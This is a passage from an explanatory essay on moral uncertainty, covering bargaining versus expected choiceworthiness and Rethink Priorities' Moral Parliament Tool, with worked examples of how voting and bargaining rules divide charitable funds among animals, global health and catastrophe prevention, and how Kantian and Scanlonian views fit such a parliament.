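Bargaining handles some extreme cases better than expected choiceworthiness does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about ten quintillion of them are alive. Following expected choiceworthiness, she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, even though she thinks this is almost certainly pointless. If she instead divided her resources among the theories, the one that counts insects would start with a tiny share. But bargaining can still favour an unlikely theory if the outcome without an agreement would be terrible by its rivals' standards and hardly matter by its own. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

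### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities built an online Moral Parliament Tool that applies these rules to 19 invented charitable projects. Users choose how many delegates to give each "worldview", which combines an ethical theory with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has weights from 0 to 1 for a project's effects, based on whom they help, whether those helped are alive yet, whether the effects create good things or prevent bad ones, and what kind of value they produce. A project's scale is the value it would have if it succeeded and all its effects had full weight. The tool multiplies this scale by the weights and by the share of the project's benefits in each category, and adjusts for the risk that the project will fail or backfire.

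Suppose projects are scored only by their scale and who benefits. A health project has a scale of 100, with 90% of its benefits going to people and 10% to birds and mammals. It scores 95 under a worldview that gives people a weight of 1 and these animals 0.5, and 90 under one that gives animals no weight. A shrimp project with a scale of 10,000 scores 300 under the first worldview, if shrimp have a weight of 0.03, and 0 under the second. If the two worldviews have equal credence, the shrimp project averages 150 and the health project 92.5.

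The table shows results for three parliaments. The first gives every worldview the same number of delegates. The second represents effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways to do good, and is based on a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds identified most with utilitarianism and 3.5% with deontology. The third divides money only among animals. Half of its worldviews use the Moral Weight Project's mean welfare ranges, and the rest use the much lower neurophysiological ones.

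| Parliament | Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| All worldviews equal | Expected choiceworthiness | Nearly all to shrimp |
| All worldviews equal | Approval voting | Mainly global health |
| All worldviews equal | Splitting by credence | Many causes |
| Effective altruists | My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Effective altruists | Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp and AI projects |
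| Effective altruists | Ranked choice | Shrimp |
| Effective altruists | Approval voting | Many causes, with little for standard global health |
| Effective altruists | Splitting or Nash bargaining | The widest range of causes |
| Animals only | Maximin | Chickens |
| Animals only | Ranked choice | Shrimp |
| Animals only | Splitting by credence | Several kinds of animals |
| Animals only | Nash bargaining | Chickens, shrimp and insects |

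In ranked choice, delegates rank single projects, so one project always gets everything. Maximin picks the option whose lowest score across the worldviews is highest. This is probably why it favours chickens, which score higher than shrimp on the neurophysiological ranges, where both get their lowest scores. Under Nash bargaining, the delegates in the animals-only parliament gave up funding for fish, which neither group of worldviews ranked first.

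In the parliament with equal representation, expected choiceworthiness favours the shrimp project because the worldviews that value it do so very highly. Approval voting favours global health because every worldview there cares about human suffering. But equal representation brings back the problem of counting theories, since adding several more kinds of utilitarian would give animals more delegates. In the parliament of effective altruists, approval voting gives standard global health projects surprisingly little, so the rule doesn't always favour people. Splitting by credence is steadier. When utilitarians got half the seats in the parliament that began with equal representation, the share for animals grew noticeably but not enormously.

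Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, used the tool to test how much the result depends on the rule. With the same credences and the same facts, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animals or to preventing catastrophes, depending on the rule. In a parliament made up only of consequentialists, he also added a tenth project, which aimed to reduce the worst pest control practices. This changed the result substantially under the Borda rule, which awards points by rank, but only slightly under most of the others.

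In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with the tool's designers, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe animal welfare work as robust across many kinds of uncertainty, because it often has a good chance of success and a very large scale. That is a reason to fund it for someone who is unsure about facts or about how much risk to take, but less so for someone unsure which rule to use, since approval voting mainly funded global health when every worldview had the same number of delegates.

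### A Kantian delegate who counts animals

The tool's default Kantian profile gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, counts justice but not pleasure or pain, and is very risk-averse. Its treatment of animals is a fair sketch of Kant's own view, but Korsgaard would reject it, and the tool's designers concede that many Kantians think animals matter morally.

Suppose a parliament of 100 delegates uses approval voting to choose between a clinic and a campaign against hen cages. Forty-five delegates approve only of the clinic, 35 approve only of the campaign, and the other 20 are Kantians. If the Kantians follow Kant, they approve only of the clinic, which wins by 65 to 35. If they follow Korsgaard, they approve of the clinic and probably also of the campaign, although she might object that farmers will still kill the hens. If they approve of both, the clinic wins by 65 to 55.

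If the alternative to the campaign is a vaccine trial on monkeys instead of the clinic, Kant's delegates might approve, but Korsgaard's would not, because she opposes animal experiments. If all twenty Kantian delegates follow Korsgaard, the campaign wins 55 to 45. If ten follow Kant and vote for the trial, the trial wins 55 to 45. Korsgaard's delegates therefore make more difference when a project uses animals than when it only fails to help them.

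Changing the default Kantian's weight for animals from 0 to 1 would not make it represent Korsgaard's view. The tool would still multiply that weight by a project's scale, so the shrimp project would get an enormous score because it helps so many shrimp. Korsgaard refuses to add up benefits in this way. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some worldviews may not suit this kind of scoring. Deontologists might care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it has, and might behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament.

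Approval voting better suits delegates who think some projects are always wrong, because they can refuse to approve those projects. But it gives their refusal to allow an experiment on monkeys the same weight as another delegate's mild preference for a different charity. In a bargain, delegates who think nothing could justify the experiment would refuse any deal that included it. Davis asks whether delegates who refuse to compromise are more like coalition partners driving a hard bargain or like terrorists, whom real parliaments often exclude. Excluding them may mean that a strong objection to using animals counts for nothing, but including them may let them block agreements that every other delegate wants.

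The choice of rule may not be neutral between theories either. Davis speculates that Scanlon would reject expected choiceworthiness and perhaps every kind of voting, because Scanlon thinks one person's strong complaint can defeat a principle even if many others would gain a little from it. Scanlon might prefer something closer to maximin, which gives most weight to the least satisfied theory. A utilitarian would more likely accept a weighted average. People who divide their credence between Scanlon and Singer may therefore have to divide it between rules as well. Davis thinks such people would probably not strongly favour global health, animals or preventing catastrophes. But they would still need a way to combine the rules, and averaging the rules' recommendations is itself a rule Scanlon might reject.
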